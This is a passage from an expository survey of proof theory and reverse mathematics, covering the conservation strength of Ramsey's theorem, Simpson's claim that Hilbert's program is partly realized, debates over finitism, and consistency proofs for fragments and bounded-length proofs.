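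It does this by counting the formulas that refinements of the construction can make permanently false. Let g(d) be the greatest number of formulas that d refinements can rule out in this way. The function g never decreases and cannot exceed a fixed bound, so g(d + 1) = g(d) for some d. After d refinements that rule out g(d) formulas, no further refinement can rule out another, so the construction can still make the first remaining formula true. To handle an arbitrary list, Patey replaces its formulas with statements of the form "at least i of these formulas are true". Patey states that the overall plan was his, that the AI model proved the lemma, and that he rewrote its proof completely.

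It remains open whether the same holds for theorems that generalize RT²₂ to trees. In *Π⁰₄ conservation of a Carlson-Simpson lemma for 1-variable words* (2026), Le Houérou and Patey proved that one of them is conservative for ∀Π⁰₄ sentences.

Logicians have also measured how much longer proofs become without RT²₂. In 2020, Kołodziejczyk, Wong and Yokoyama gave a polynomial-time algorithm that turns proofs of ∀Π⁰₃ sentences in WKL₀ with RT²₂ into proofs in RCA₀. Le Houérou and Patey extended this in 2026 to ∀Π⁰₄ sentences, with BΣ₂ added to RCA₀. For these sentences, eliminating RT²₂ therefore lengthens a proof only polynomially. The enormous growth in proof length still comes from the step from IΣ₁ to PRA.

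The choice of base theory also matters. Kołodziejczyk and colleagues showed that over a weaker base theory, which has exponentiation but lacks Σ⁰₁ induction, RT²₂ shortens some proofs by more than any fixed tower of exponentials.

### Where reducibility stops

Ramsey's theorem is finitarily reducible for pairs but not for triples. Yokoyama recounts in *Recent studies on the proof-theoretic strength of Ramsey's theorem for pairs* that Jockusch found a computable colouring of triples whose infinite homogeneous sets all compute the halting problem. One such colouring makes a triple x < y < z blue if some program numbered below x halts after more than y steps but within z steps, and red otherwise.

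Let H be an infinite homogeneous set. Its triples cannot all be blue, because only finitely many programs have numbers below the least element of H, and if y is large enough, every one of them that ever halts does so within y steps. So all the triples are red. To find out whether program 5 halts, we take an x in H above 5 and the next element y of H, and run the program for y steps. If it has not halted by then, it never will, because H contains arbitrarily large z and all the triples {x, y, z} are red.

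The same argument works for programs that consult a given set, so over RCA₀ Ramsey's theorem for triples implies ACA₀, and ACA₀ proves the theorem. Since ACA₀ proves Con(PRA), the theorem is not finitarily reducible. For the same reason, the existence of maximal ideals, the monotone convergence theorem and the Ascoli lemma are not finitarily reducible, and neither are theorems equivalent to still stronger systems, such as the Cantor–Bendixson theorem.

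For pairs, whether Ramsey's theorem is finitarily reducible depends on whether the number of colours is fixed in advance. Suppose the colours are red, blue and green. If we treat blue and green as one colour, RT²₂ gives an infinite set whose pairs are either all red or all blue or green. In the second case we apply RT²₂ again within that set. The theorem for any fixed number of colours follows from RT²₂ in this way and is finitarily reducible. Proving RT², the single statement covering every number of colours, this way would need induction on the number of applications, and RCA₀ does not allow induction for statements of this kind.

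RT² is much stronger. Hirst showed that it implies BΣ₃, the collection principle for Σ₃ formulas. Slaman and Yokoyama proved in *The strength of Ramsey's theorem for pairs and arbitrarily many colors* (2017) that RT², even when combined with WKL₀, implies nothing more about numbers than BΣ₃ does.

The extra strength comes from colours that we can only approximate. Suppose each number x has one of k colours, and a computation guesses that colour at each stage y. The guess f(x, y) may change finitely often before it settles on the right colour. We colour the pair {x, y}, with x < y, by f(x, y). If all the pairs from an infinite set H have colour i, then the guesses for each x in H settle on i, so infinitely many numbers have colour i. This is the pigeonhole principle for approximated colours, and it corresponds to BΣ₃, as the ordinary version does to BΣ₂. The earlier trick of colouring pairs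 only "same" or "different" does not work here, because no finite computation decides whether two numbers have the same final colour.

BΣ₃ implies IΣ₂, which allows induction on n for the statement that the fast-growing function Fₙ(x) has a value for every x. WKL₀ proves this statement for each fixed n, but not for all n at once. Using this induction, RT² proves that Fₓ(x) always has a value, and hence that the Ackermann function does, which PRA cannot prove. Since IΣ₂ also proves Con(PRA), RT² fails Simpson's test even for Π⁰₁ sentences. Kołodziejczyk and Yokoyama's bounds on finite sets fit this result. For k colours, they require an exponent of 300ᵏ⁻¹n instead of 300n. PRA proves that sets of the required size exist for each fixed k, but a proof that covers every k at once needs ωᵐ-large sets for every m, and the existence of all of these is equivalent to the totality of the Ackermann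 function.

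## Simpson's claim that Hilbert's program is partly realized

Simpson first put his case to an audience made up largely of philosophers, at a symposium in Washington in December 1985 called "Hilbert's Program Sixty Years Later". He argued that the conservation theorem for WKL₀, combined with the mathematics that WKL₀ proves, achieves a significant part of what Hilbert had wanted. Simpson's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

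1. PRA captures finitary reasoning exactly.
2. WKL₀ is conservative over PRA for Π⁰₁ sentences.
3. Finitary reasoning is enough to prove this conservation theorem.
4. WKL₀ proves a large part of ordinary mathematics.
5. Therefore a large part of infinitary mathematics is justified in Hilbert's sense.

Simpson's conclusion is about what theorems such as Heine–Borel can be used to prove, not whether they are true. The Heine–Borel theorem is about infinite collections of intervals, and Hilbert gave such ideal statements no finitary content of their own. Eastaugh (2018), in *Computational reverse mathematics and foundational analysis*, describes the theorem as legitimized for use as a lemma. If someone uses it in WKL₀ to prove a Π⁰₁ sentence, that sentence also has a finitary proof. Hilbert compared ideal mathematics to a physical theory, whose general laws we can verify only in individual instances.

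Nobody disputes the conservation theorem itself. The debate has been about the other premises, and about whether the conclusion matches Hilbert's aims.

### What counts as finitary

Hilbert never said exactly where finitary reasoning ends. Simpson does not fault him for this, because Hilbert was planning a consistency proof that everyone would recognize as finitary, which would have made an exact boundary unnecessary. Simpson needs one because he claims that every Π⁰₁ theorem of WKL₀ has a finitary proof.

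He took the boundary from Tait's 1981 article "Finitism". Tait started from a puzzle: how can anyone prove a general statement about the natural numbers without presupposing the infinite totality of them? His answer includes two claims, which philosophers now call Tait's theses:

- The finitist functions are precisely the primitive recursive functions.
- The Π⁰₁ sentences that a finitist can prove are precisely those that PRA proves.

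Simpson found Tait's case convincing, adding only that PRA seems to be exactly what remains of mathematics after removing every infinitary concept. But Schirn and Niebergall (2005), in *Finitism = PRA?*, called the thesis about functions disputable and the thesis about theorems untenable. Mihai Ganea considered Tait too liberal and made two narrower proposals in 2010. Kreisel thought that finitary provability extends as far as first-order arithmetic. He reached this result by letting the finitist reflect on what he has already accepted, add a principle stating that it is sound, and repeat.

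If Kreisel is right, Simpson's argument still works, because first-order arithmetic proves everything that PRA proves, but his conclusion would be too modest. ACA₀ is conservative over first-order arithmetic for sentences about numbers, so the Ascoli lemma, the existence of maximal ideals and Ramsey's theorem for triples would also be finitarily reducible. If Ganea is right, the argument fails as it stands, because a proof in PRA might use non-finitary methods. Simpson would need a system weaker than WKL₀ that is conservative over a theory weaker than PRA.

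Much of the dispute concerns a single function. In a simplified form due to Rózsa Péter and Raphael Robinson, three equations define Ackermann's function:

π(0, x) = x + 1

π(i + 1, 0) = π(i, 1)

π(i + 1, x + 1) = π(i, π(i + 1, x))

For example, π(1, 1) = π(0, π(1, 0)) = π(0, π(0, 1)) = π(0, 2) = 3. Fixing i gives one row of values. Row 1 is x + 2, row 2 is 2x + 3, row 3 is 2ˣ⁺³ − 3, and row 4 at x = 2 is already 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ − 3. Each row is a primitive recursive function, but the function of both i and x is not.

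A finitist might accept the function because anyone can follow the equations, and every calculation with them ends. We can prove that the calculations end by showing, by induction on i, that row i has a value for every x. That statement is Π⁰₂, so the induction step assumes something about infinitely many x at once. In an abstract listed on PhilPapers, Tait points out that Hilbert explicitly rejected this kind of induction as a finitary method. Tait says the consistency proof for PRA in the *Grundlagen der Mathematik* uses such induction, and he rejects the reading that it relies on a function that enumerates the primitive recursive functions.

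Kreisel cited Hilbert's discussion of Ackermann's function in *On the infinite* as evidence that Hilbert considered it finitary. Tait replied that Hilbert regarded it as finitary only relative to a system of types that is not itself finitary. Simpson similarly notes that Hilbert introduced such recursions as part of a supposed proof of the continuum hypothesis and never claimed that they were finitary on their face. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Zach concluded in 1998 that Hilbert's finitism did not go beyond primitive recursion in the early 1920s. Later, however, Hilbert and especially Bernays probably did regard the Ackermann function and similarly defined functions as finitary.

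This finding is a weaker objection to Simpson than it may seem. In the mailing-list exchange *Finitism and primitive recursive arithmetic*, Zach (2021) agreed that PRA is the best analysis of what Hilbert should have meant, and limited his doubts to whether Hilbert's school used stronger methods in practice. He thought Tait agreed with him about the history. Simpson's first premise requires only the claim about what finitary reasoning is, so the history matters only if Simpson also wants to say that Hilbert would have drawn the same boundary.

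Simpson also replied to readers who insist on admitting the Ackermann function as finitistic. He thought reverse mathematics showed that such small extensions would not significantly enlarge the class of reducible theorems. Later work on Ramsey's theorem provides a possible exception. The theorem for pairs and any number of colours implies that the Ackermann function always has a value, so a finitism that admits functions of this kind might also admit that theorem. But the theorems listed for WKL₀ do not depend on this question, so in that respect Simpson was right.

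### A finitary proof of the conservation theorem

The third premise prevents the argument from being circular. Eastaugh argues that even a correct infinitary proof of conservation cannot establish a finitary reduction, because it would use ideal methods to show that ideal methods are acceptable.

Sieg's procedure for turning WKL₀ proofs into PRA proofs avoids the circle because PRA proves that the procedure works. The philosopher John Burgess asked whether the model-theoretic arguments could also be made finitary. Friedman (1999), in *Finitist proofs of conservation*, answered that they could, and that the result needs only a small part of PRA. He used EFA*, a theory with addition, multiplication and induction for formulas with bounded quantifiers. Its one further axiom is that for every n there is a sequence of n numbers that starts with 0 and in which each later number is 2 raised to the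 power of the one before (0, 1, 2, 4, 16, 65536 and so on).

Friedman's method replaces a model with a list of axioms. He adds to PRA a symbol I and the axiom that I is an initial segment with no largest element, lying below some enormous number c, instead of cutting off a nonstandard model below c. He proves that this creates no contradiction by manipulating finite derivations. He then interprets the numbers of WKL₀ as members of a segment defined from I. The whole argument is about which strings can be derived from which others. He also claimed that EFA* is the best possible theory for this purpose, because over a weaker arithmetic the conservation theorem is equivalent to the axiom about sequences.

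### Checking proofs one at a time

Burgess (2010), in *On the outside looking in*, accepts that the conservation theorem has a finitary proof but asks what a finitist may conclude from it. He takes the real target of Hilbert's program to have been the finitism of Leopold Kronecker, a nineteenth-century mathematician who had objected to some of Hilbert's early work. For a finitist of this kind, a mathematical statement is really meaningful only if it is no more complex than a generalization whose every instance one can verify by computation. Hilbert wanted to convince such finitists that classical mathematics, even if "meaningless", is a useful instrument for establishing meaningful statements. An argument that only non-finitists can follow to the end would not convince them.

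The difficulty comes from Tait's own remark that his theses describe finitism from the outside. They divide arbitrary functions from numbers to numbers into those that are finitary and those that are not. A finitist neither understands nor accepts the notion of an arbitrary function, so he cannot judge whether the theses are true. He can learn from the conservation theorem that every WKL₀ proof of a Π⁰₁ sentence can be turned into a proof in PRA, but not that every PRA proof is finitary.

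Suppose that someone proves 1 + n = n + 1 in WKL₀ by some extravagant route through noncomputable sets, and that Sieg's procedure returns the familiar PRA proof by induction:

1. S0 + 0 = S0
2. S0 + S(x) = S(S0 + x)
3. If S0 + x = S(x), then S0 + S(x) = S(S(x))
4. S0 + x = S(x)

The first two lines are instructions for adding a number to 1. The finitist sees that they always lead to a result, because each use of line 2 removes one S from the second number. Line 3 follows from line 2 by replacing equals with equals. Line 4 uses induction, and he accepts it because for any given numeral, such as SSS0, he can start from line 1 and apply line 3 the required number of times. He has proved the sentence by his own standards, without relying on the infinite sets in the original proof.

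If the procedure returns a different proof, he has to start again. The new proof may involve functions he has never seen, and he must convince himself that the equations for each always lead to a value. He can do this for any particular proof, because it contains only finitely many functions, each defined from earlier ones.

To save himself this work, the finitist would need to prove in general that, for every string q, if q is a PRA proof, then the last line of q is true for every numeral. The obvious way to prove this is by induction on the number of lines, showing that the axioms are true and that the rules preserve truth. But "true" must then apply to lines containing any of PRA's functions, so he would need a single method for calculating the value of every PRA term.

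No single primitive recursive method can evaluate all primitive recursive functions. We can list the primitive recursive functions of one variable as f₀, f₁, f₂, …, in the order of their definitions. If there were such a method, we could use it to calculate d(x) = fₓ(x) + 1, so d would be primitive recursive. Then d would be f_k for some k, and f_k(k) would equal f_k(k) + 1, which is impossible. So if Tait's thesis about functions is correct, the finitist can evaluate each primitive recursive function but has no single finitary method that evaluates them all.

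The general result is a reflection principle for PRA, so it implies Con(PRA). By Gödel's theorem, PRA therefore cannot prove it, and by Tait's thesis about theorems, the finitist cannot prove it either. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Marcus Giaquinto (1983) and Walter Dean (2015) for this last step.

Detlefsen had proposed in 1979 that a finitist may use a restricted version of the ω-rule, which allows one to infer that every number has a property from the fact that 0 has it, 1 has it, 2 has it and so on. In one natural form, the restricted rule allows the conclusion "every n has the property A" once there is a finitary proof that PRA proves A(n) for each numeral n. To see that this rule immediately gives the finitist Con(PRA), which he lacks, let A(n) be "n does not code a PRA proof of 0 = 1". If n does not code such a proof, PRA proves A(n) by calculation. If n does code one, PRA is inconsistent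 and proves everything, including A(n). PRA can carry out this reasoning for all n, so the rule applies. Anyone who doubts that a finitist is entitled to the general statement about PRA therefore has the same reason to doubt that he is entitled to the rule. Ignjatović criticized Detlefsen's proposal in 1994.

Dean argues that some foundational views justify one theory and nothing stronger, and gives Tait's finitism as an example. A finitist of this kind could accept every PRA proof he is shown and still refuse to say that PRA is consistent, strange as that may seem. Dean therefore rejects what he calls the implicit commitment thesis, which many philosophers hold. According to this thesis, anyone who accepts the axioms of a theory is also committed to statements that the theory cannot prove, such as its consistency.

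Brauer's *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (2022) keeps a version of the thesis but agrees that it does not apply to the finitist. Brauer argues that if you are mathematically certain of a theory T, any reason to doubt "if T proves A, then A" would also be a reason to doubt the axioms of T. This argument requires you to accept the theory under some description, such as a finite list of axioms and axiom schemas whose full range you grasp. Tait's finitist has no such description of what he accepts. The logician's description of PRA includes the clause that any two functions already defined can be used to define a third by recursion. The finitist accepts each use of this clause as it comes up, but to endorse the clause itself he would have to say something about all such functions.

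### What is left to the finitist

The finitist can still use WKL₀ to look for proofs. If he finds a WKL₀ proof of a Π⁰₁ sentence, he can run the procedure and check the resulting PRA proof. But when that proof is too long to write down, he cannot check it and has no general theorem to rely on instead.

Eastaugh describes a way out that Burgess suggested. The finitist can weaken WKL₀ by replacing Σ⁰₁ induction with induction for formulas with bounded quantifiers, plus an axiom stating that 2ⁿ exists for every n. The resulting system, WKL*, still includes weak König's lemma. In 1991 Sieg gave a finitary proof that WKL* is conservative for Π⁰₁ sentences over a weaker theory with the same induction and the same axiom about 2ⁿ. Every function that the weaker theory proves total grows no faster than a tower of exponentials of fixed height, and PRA has a method that evaluates all of these functions.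 PRA can therefore prove that the weaker theory is sound for Π⁰₁ sentences. The finitist thus has a single theorem that covers every WKL* proof of a Π⁰₁ sentence, and he can believe the conclusion without translating the proof.

Eastaugh says that WKL* proves many, but not all, of the ordinary theorems that WKL₀ proves. Simpson and Rick Smith showed in 1986 that one of the exceptions is the theorem that every polynomial over a countable field is a product of irreducible polynomials. The natural proof uses a factorization with as many factors as possible. The statement "there is a factorization with at least n factors" is Σ⁰₁, so proving that there is a largest such n takes Σ⁰₁ induction, which WKL* lacks.

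The finitist's only guarantee for WKL₀ as a whole is that its Π⁰₁ theorems are true if PRA is consistent. He understands this condition but cannot prove it.

How much of this problem remains depends on where finitary reasoning ends. Someone who accepts the Ackermann function can bound the length of any primitive recursive calculation, because he can find, from the definitions involved, a row of the function that exceeds the number of steps. This gives him a method for evaluating every term of PRA, and he can go on to prove Con(PRA), so for him a single theorem covers all WKL₀ proofs. The same is true on Kreisel's reading, since first-order arithmetic proves Con(PRA). But neither has such a theorem for the system that marks the limit of his own reasoning. Kreisel's finitist has the same difficulty with ACA₀ that Tait's has with WKL₀. Simpson remarks that admitting the Ackermann function would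 change little. This is right about which theorems are reducible, but admitting the function does change what the finitist can assert about the reduction.

Simpson's parallel proposal for predicativism raises the same issue. Predicativists accept the natural numbers as a completed totality but reject definitions of a set that quantify over all sets, including the one being defined. ATR₀ goes beyond any single predicative theory, but every Π¹₁ sentence it proves is also a theorem of some predicative theory. Predicativists can prove this conservation theorem, but they still have to check each resulting proof, because the analysis that identifies the predicative theories uses an ordinal they cannot recognize as legitimate.

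Burgess's objection does not affect people who already accept PRA as a whole. They can correctly conclude that every Π⁰₁ sentence provable in WKL₀ has a finitary proof in Tait's sense. But most of them already believed that WKL₀ is sound, so they did not need reassurance. The objection matters to Simpson's argument to the extent that he wants to persuade a sceptic about the infinite.

### How far the fourth premise reaches

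Simpson claimed only a partial realization, which leaves out the ordinary theorems that are not finitarily reducible. Eastaugh thinks that a finitist can see for himself which theorems are reducible and which are not, because the reversals use a base theory that is itself finitarily reducible. Eastaugh's own discussion of predicativism implies a qualification. The finitist can prove that the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem (every bounded sequence of reals has a convergent subsequence) implies ACA₀ over the base theory, and therefore implies Con(PRA). To conclude that the theorem is not reducible, he also has to know that PRA does not prove Con(PRA), which he can prove only by assuming that PRA is consistent.

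Another objection is that WKL₀ is ad hoc and expresses no coherent philosophical position. Simpson replied that WKL₀ and its extension WKL₀⁺ formalize compactness and the Baire category theorem, which appear throughout mathematics. He admitted that a philosopher who knew nothing of mathematical practice might never propose such systems, but thought that mathematicians may choose principles to suit the needs of mathematics, as long as those principles are compatible with the other sciences and with sound philosophy.

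Eastaugh agrees that WKL₀ is a natural place to stop, since many ordinary theorems are equivalent to weak König's lemma and no comparable list exists for the Baire principle. But stronger systems, such as WKL₀⁺ and WKL₀ combined with Ramsey's theorem for pairs and two colours, are just as reducible to finitary mathematics. So the systems that mathematicians find natural are not the strongest that a finitary reduction can justify.

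### Whether this is Hilbert's program

Detlefsen objected to the conclusion in 1990 on the ground that Hilbert had no need to demand conservativity. As an instrument, ideal mathematics must not prove false finitary statements, but it may prove true ones that finitary methods cannot. For example, PRA + Con(PRA) is not conservative over PRA, but that does not make it less reliable. On this view, it is no objection to using Z₂ that it proves more Π⁰₁ sentences than PRA, and conservativity over PRA is the wrong test of a system.

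The difficulty is showing that the instrument is reliable. For Π⁰₁ sentences, the reliability of a theory T containing PRA amounts to Con(T), and if PRA proves Con(T), then T is conservative over PRA after all. Dropping the demand for conservativity therefore helps only someone who rejects Tait's theses and thinks that finitary reasoning goes beyond PRA, as Detlefsen did when he proposed the restricted ω-rule.

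Galloway's doctoral thesis, *Finitism* (MIT, 1991), also argues that Hilbert mainly wanted to show that classical mathematics, and analysis in particular, is a conservative extension of finitary mathematics. In his 1999 reply to Friedman, Simpson likewise says that Hilbert probably intended conservativity and relative consistency. He distinguishes consistency relative to PRA, which can be proved for WKL₀, from consistency proved within PRA, which Gödel's theorem rules out for any system that contains PRA. Zach's reading of the texts leaves open what Hilbert intended.

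Sieg, who moderated the 1985 symposium, complained in 1990 that Simpson had misread Hilbert, and suggested that Simpson's project might be better described as a partial realization of Kronecker's views on foundations. The criticism is partly fair. Kronecker wanted to rebuild mathematics on the whole numbers, and Simpson's procedure removes the infinite from proofs one theorem at a time, whereas Hilbert wanted to leave infinitary mathematics as it was and justify all of it with a single proof. But if Burgess is right that Hilbert's program was aimed at Kronecker's finitism, a reduction that satisfies a follower of Kronecker is also the kind of evidence Hilbert needed. Eastaugh sets the historical question aside, since Simpson's position may be defensible whether or not Hilbert would have recognized it.

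Simpson could not dismiss the complaint so easily, because he judged other projects by their faithfulness to Hilbert. After Gödel's incompleteness theorems, several logicians replaced finitary reasoning with something stronger and looked for reductions to that. Solomon Feferman described his reduction of mathematics to predicative principles as a "relativized" form of Hilbert's program. Gödel used computable functions of higher type, and Gentzen used infinite ordinals. Simpson called these achievements ingenious but denied that they contributed to Hilbert's program. He argued that finitary reasoning has a clear physical meaning and that all scientific thought requires it, whereas a sceptic can dismiss predicative or intuitionistic principles too as arbitrary mental constructions.

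### What the reduction gains

In Simpson's view, a finitary reduction of infinitary proofs shows that when such a proof ends in a finitary statement, that statement is true in the real world. He granted that the reduction adds nothing to our confidence in the proofs' formal correctness. He thought mathematics needed this defence because influential writers had questioned whether it refers to anything. The physicist Eugene Wigner had called the usefulness of mathematics in physics inexplicable, and the historian Morris Kline had argued in a popular book that mathematics contains no truth. Simpson complained that the established philosophies of mathematics had no good answer, because each either gives mathematics no subject matter or gives it one with no necessary connection to the physical world.

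The defence depends on the claim that finitary statements describe the world. Simpson said that they refer in a relatively unproblematic way to discrete or cyclical processes. This is plausible for 2 + 3 = 3 + 2, but much less so for PRA theorems about towers of exponentials, which exceed the number of particles in the observable universe after a few steps. Simpson knew that ultrafinitists reject such numbers, and he answered that they had neither refuted finitary mathematics nor shown what an ultrafinitist textbook would look like. This defends the practice of finitary mathematics well, but it does not explain what the largest numbers correspond to in the physical world.

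At the symposium, the logician Nicolas Goodman asked why anyone should continue with Hilbert's program after Gödel had shown it to be impossible, when mathematicians could instead appeal to an intuition of the universe of sets. This universe is built in stages, each containing every set of objects from earlier stages. Simpson replied that only the first few stages resemble anything in external reality, and that the rest are a huge extrapolation from a crude model of abstract thought. Gödel had proposed supporting axioms about this universe by checking their consequences for numbers, but Simpson thought such tests hard to carry out. He held that Gödel's theorem rules out only a total realization of the program, and that it made defending mathematics more urgent by giving writers like Kline an argument against it.

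Simpson did not think finitary reduction was the only possible defence of infinitary mathematics. One might also try to interpret a substantial part of it directly in the physical world, perhaps using continuous processes and Aristotle's idea of a potential infinity, which can always be extended but is never complete. Of the approaches he considered, he found the indirect one through finitary reasoning the most convincing.

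## Other weakened forms of self-certification

Simpson kept Hilbert's finitary standard of proof but sought to justify only part of mathematics. Logicians have also tried other ways around Gödel's theorem. Some argue from a stronger standpoint than the finitary one. Others keep the theory but claim less about it, considering only some of its axioms or only proofs up to a given length. Still others weaken the theory until Gödel's theorem no longer applies to it, or express its consistency in a different form.

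### Feferman's relativized program

Solomon Feferman, who spoke at the same 1985 symposium as Simpson, surveyed the results of proof theory in *Hilbert's Program Relativized* (1988) and organized them by the foundational aims they serve. Hilbert had wanted to reduce all of infinitary mathematics to finitary mathematics. Feferman kept the idea of reduction but allowed other pairs of theories, such as reducing a theory of arbitrary sets to a theory of numbers, or a classical theory to a constructive one.

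A reduction in this sense requires more than conservativity. A theory T reduces to a theory U, for a given class of sentences, if an algorithm turns every T-proof of a sentence in the class into a U-proof of the same sentence, and U proves that the algorithm always succeeds. Sieg's procedure for WKL₀ and PRA meets this condition. In *Relating Theories*, Michael Rathjen credits Feferman and Sieg with the first steps toward a formal definition and defends their view that this notion of reduction explains more than rival ways of comparing theories.

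A standard example is the reduction of ACA₀ to first-order arithmetic, usually called Peano arithmetic (PA). PA proves every sentence about numbers that ACA₀ proves. The argument resembles the one for RCA₀ and IΣ₁, except that one adds to a model of PA every set of numbers definable by a formula about numbers, not only the computable ones. Cut elimination gives an algorithm that turns ACA₀ proofs of these sentences into PA proofs, and PRA proves that the algorithm works. So PRA proves that if PA is consistent, so is ACA₀.

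This admits much more mathematics than Simpson's reduction, including the Ascoli lemma, which is not finitarily reducible. The guarantee also covers every sentence about numbers, however many quantifiers it has, whereas the guarantee for WKL₀ over PRA covers only Π⁰₂ sentences. Someone who accepts the natural numbers as a completed totality, but doubts arbitrary sets of them, can use all of ACA₀ to prove facts about numbers.

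Feferman's approach gives up the finitary starting point. PA has induction for formulas with any number of unbounded quantifiers, which a sceptic about the infinite has no reason to accept. The approach does allow a further reduction. In 1933 Gödel and Gentzen independently translated PA into Heyting arithmetic, which has the same axioms but uses intuitionistic logic. The translation replaces "A or B" with "it is not the case that A and B are both false", and "some number has the property" with "it is not the case that every number lacks it". The law of excluded middle, "A or not A", then becomes the claim that A and its negation are not both false, which an intuitionist accepts. An intuitionist must therefore grant that PA is consistent if his own arithmetic is, but the translation gives him no finitary proof that his own arithmetic is consistent.

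By calling his version of the program "relativized," Feferman concedes part of Simpson's protest that such work no longer belongs to Hilbert's program. Feferman's reductions show which outlook is enough for which mathematics, and they are informative even to someone who accepts neither the outlook nor the mathematics. But Simpson is right that they cannot start, as Hilbert wanted, from something nobody doubts.

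### Consistency of fragments

PA has infinitely many axioms because it has a separate induction axiom for each formula, but any one proof uses only finitely many of them. In 1952 Andrzej Mostowski proved that PA can establish the consistency of each of its finite fragments. These are ordinary, unconditional proofs of ordinary consistency sentences.

The proof uses a partial definition of truth. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all sentences of arithmetic, but for each fixed n there is a formula Trₙ that defines truth for sentences with at most n alternations of "for all" and "there is". If every quantifier in a sentence has a numerical bound, a calculation decides whether the sentence is true. If the sentence begins with one unbounded "there is an x" and its other quantifiers are bounded, it is true if the calculation succeeds for some x. Each further alternation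 adds a quantifier to the definition, so Trₙ becomes more complicated as n grows.

Now let F be a finite fragment, and choose n large enough for all its axioms. PA can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of 0 = 1 from F. By cut elimination, there is also one that contains no formula more complicated than the axioms require, so Trₙ applies to every line.
2. The axioms of F are true according to Trₙ, because they are axioms of PA and PA proves that Trₙ agrees with each of them.
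3. The rules of inference preserve truth, so by induction on the number of lines, every line is true.
4. But 0 = 1 is false according to Trₙ, so there is no such proof.

The first step matters because Con(F) covers all proofs from F at once, including those that use very complicated lemmas. In *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, Grobner (2026) sketches the argument by choosing a truth definition to suit each proof. This works for one proof at a time, but PA needs a single truth definition to prove a sentence about all of them.

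Step 3 uses induction for a formula containing Trₙ, which is more complicated than the formulas of F. PA therefore has to use axioms outside F to prove that F is consistent, and still more axioms to prove the consistency of the larger fragment it has just used. No finite list of axioms is equivalent to PA, since PA would then prove its own consistency. ACA₀ proves the same sentences about numbers as PA, but it has a finite list of axioms, so it is one of its own finite fragments and cannot prove the consistency of all of them.

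Set theory, like PA, proves the consistency of any given finite set of its axioms. Tim Chow recalled in *Forward: Provability of Consistency*, part of a 2019 debate on the foundations mailing list, that for any finite set of axioms of ZF (the standard axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice), ZF proves that those axioms have a countable model and are therefore consistent.

PA does not prove the general statement "every finite fragment of PA is consistent". If it did, it would also prove Con(PA), because it proves that any contradiction would come from some finite fragment. PA does prove "for every finite fragment F, PA proves Con(F)". Deriving the consistency of every F from this would require the reflection principle for PA's own proofs, which, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove.

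### Consistency up to a given length

Let Con_T(n) mean that no T-proof with fewer than n symbols ends in a contradiction. If T is consistent, then T proves Con_T(n) for each particular n, because there are only finitely many strings to check. The obvious proof goes through the strings one by one, so its length grows exponentially with n. Over an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, strings of length 100.

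Pavel Pudlák showed in 1986 that much shorter proofs exist. Grobner notes that for theories such as PA and ZF, Pudlák's results give proofs of Con_T(n) whose length is bounded by a polynomial in n. These proofs use the truth argument again. A proof with fewer than n symbols contains only formulas with fewer than n symbols, and a formula of roughly that size can define truth for all of them. T then proves, in a polynomial number of steps, that the definition works, that the axioms it covers are true and that the rules preserve truth. This rules out every short contradiction without examining any particular string. In 1987 Pudlák improved the bound for theories with finitely many axioms, whose shortest proofs of Con_T(n) grow at most in proportion to n.

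Harvey Friedman had already found a lower bound in 1979. His result is a finite version of Gödel's theorem, and the proof uses a sentence Dₙ that means "no T-proof of Dₙ has fewer than n symbols". Suppose T is consistent but has a proof of Dₙ with fewer than n symbols. Then Dₙ is false, and T can confirm this by checking the short proof line by line, which takes at most about nᶜ symbols for some fixed c. T would then prove both Dₙ and its negation, which is impossible because T is consistent. So if T is consistent, every T-proof of Dₙ has at least n symbols.

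T can use this reasoning to prove "if no contradiction has a proof shorter than about nᶜ, then Dₙ", and the proof is much shorter than n. If T also had a proof of Con_T(nᶜ) much shorter than n, combining the two would prove Dₙ in fewer than n symbols. So with m = nᶜ, every proof of Con_T(m) has at least about m^(1/c) symbols. Pudlák's 1987 paper raised the lower bound to a constant times n/(log n)², again for theories with finitely many axioms, so the two bounds are close.

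Suppose a theory is to certify all its own proofs of up to 10²⁰ symbols, more than anyone is likely to write. If we ignore the constants in these bounds and take logarithms to base 2, the certificate needs at least 2 × 10¹⁶ symbols. It could therefore be a few thousand times shorter than the longest proofs it covers, but it would still be far too long for anyone to write down. The stronger theory T + Con(T) proves Con_T(n) for every n in a few lines, but it relies on an assumption that T cannot justify.

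Bounded consistency statements about stronger theories seem harder to prove. Pudlák conjectured that T has no proofs of length polynomial in n that T + Con(T) is consistent up to length n, meaning that no proof of length at most n in T + Con(T) derives a contradiction. A more general conjecture, that no single theory has polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of every other theory, would imply P ≠ NP, so a proof of it is unlikely soon.

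Anton Freund and Fedor Pakhomov found in 2020 that PA does have such proofs for a theory slightly stronger than itself. The theory is PA plus the "slow" consistency of PA, which covers the first n groups of axioms only when a certain extremely fast-growing function has a value at n. The function has a value at every n, but PA cannot prove this. So slow consistency is true if and only if PA is consistent, though PA + Con(PA) is strictly stronger than PA plus slow consistency.

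### Willard's self-verifying theories

Dan Willard has studied theories with slightly too little arithmetic for Gödel's theorem to apply. They prove their own consistency because it is one of their axioms. Roughly, this self-referential axiom states that there is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with this one. Adding the same axiom to PA would make it inconsistent, because the resulting theory would satisfy the hypotheses of Gödel's theorem and still prove its own consistency. Willard's achievement is therefore finding theories that remain consistent when the axiom is added.

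Willard's theories use subtraction and division as their basic operations, which never give a result larger than the starting number. Addition and multiplication become relations between numbers. For example, 12 is the product of 3 and 4 because 12 divided by 4 is 3 and 11 divided by 4, ignoring the remainder, is 2. The theories can express "z is the product of x and y" in this way, but they do not prove that every two numbers have a product.

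This omission matters because numbers code proofs. A number with k binary digits can code a string of k bits, so coding a string twice as long takes a number with 2k digits, which is about the square of the first. A theory that cannot prove that every number has a square therefore cannot prove that every string has one twice as long. Gödel's argument converts a proof of A into a longer proof that A is provable, and such a theory cannot show that the longer proof always exists.

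How much Willard's theories can prove about themselves also depends on the notion of proof. In an ordinary, or Hilbert-style, proof system, one may prove a lemma and then use it. In a semantic tableau, one assumes the negation of the conclusion and breaks it into smaller parts until every branch contains a sentence and its negation. For example, to prove "if p and q, then p", one assumes that p and q are true and that p is false, splits the first assumption into p and q, and finds the contradiction. Every sentence in a tableau comes from the axioms or the conclusion, so there are no lemmas.

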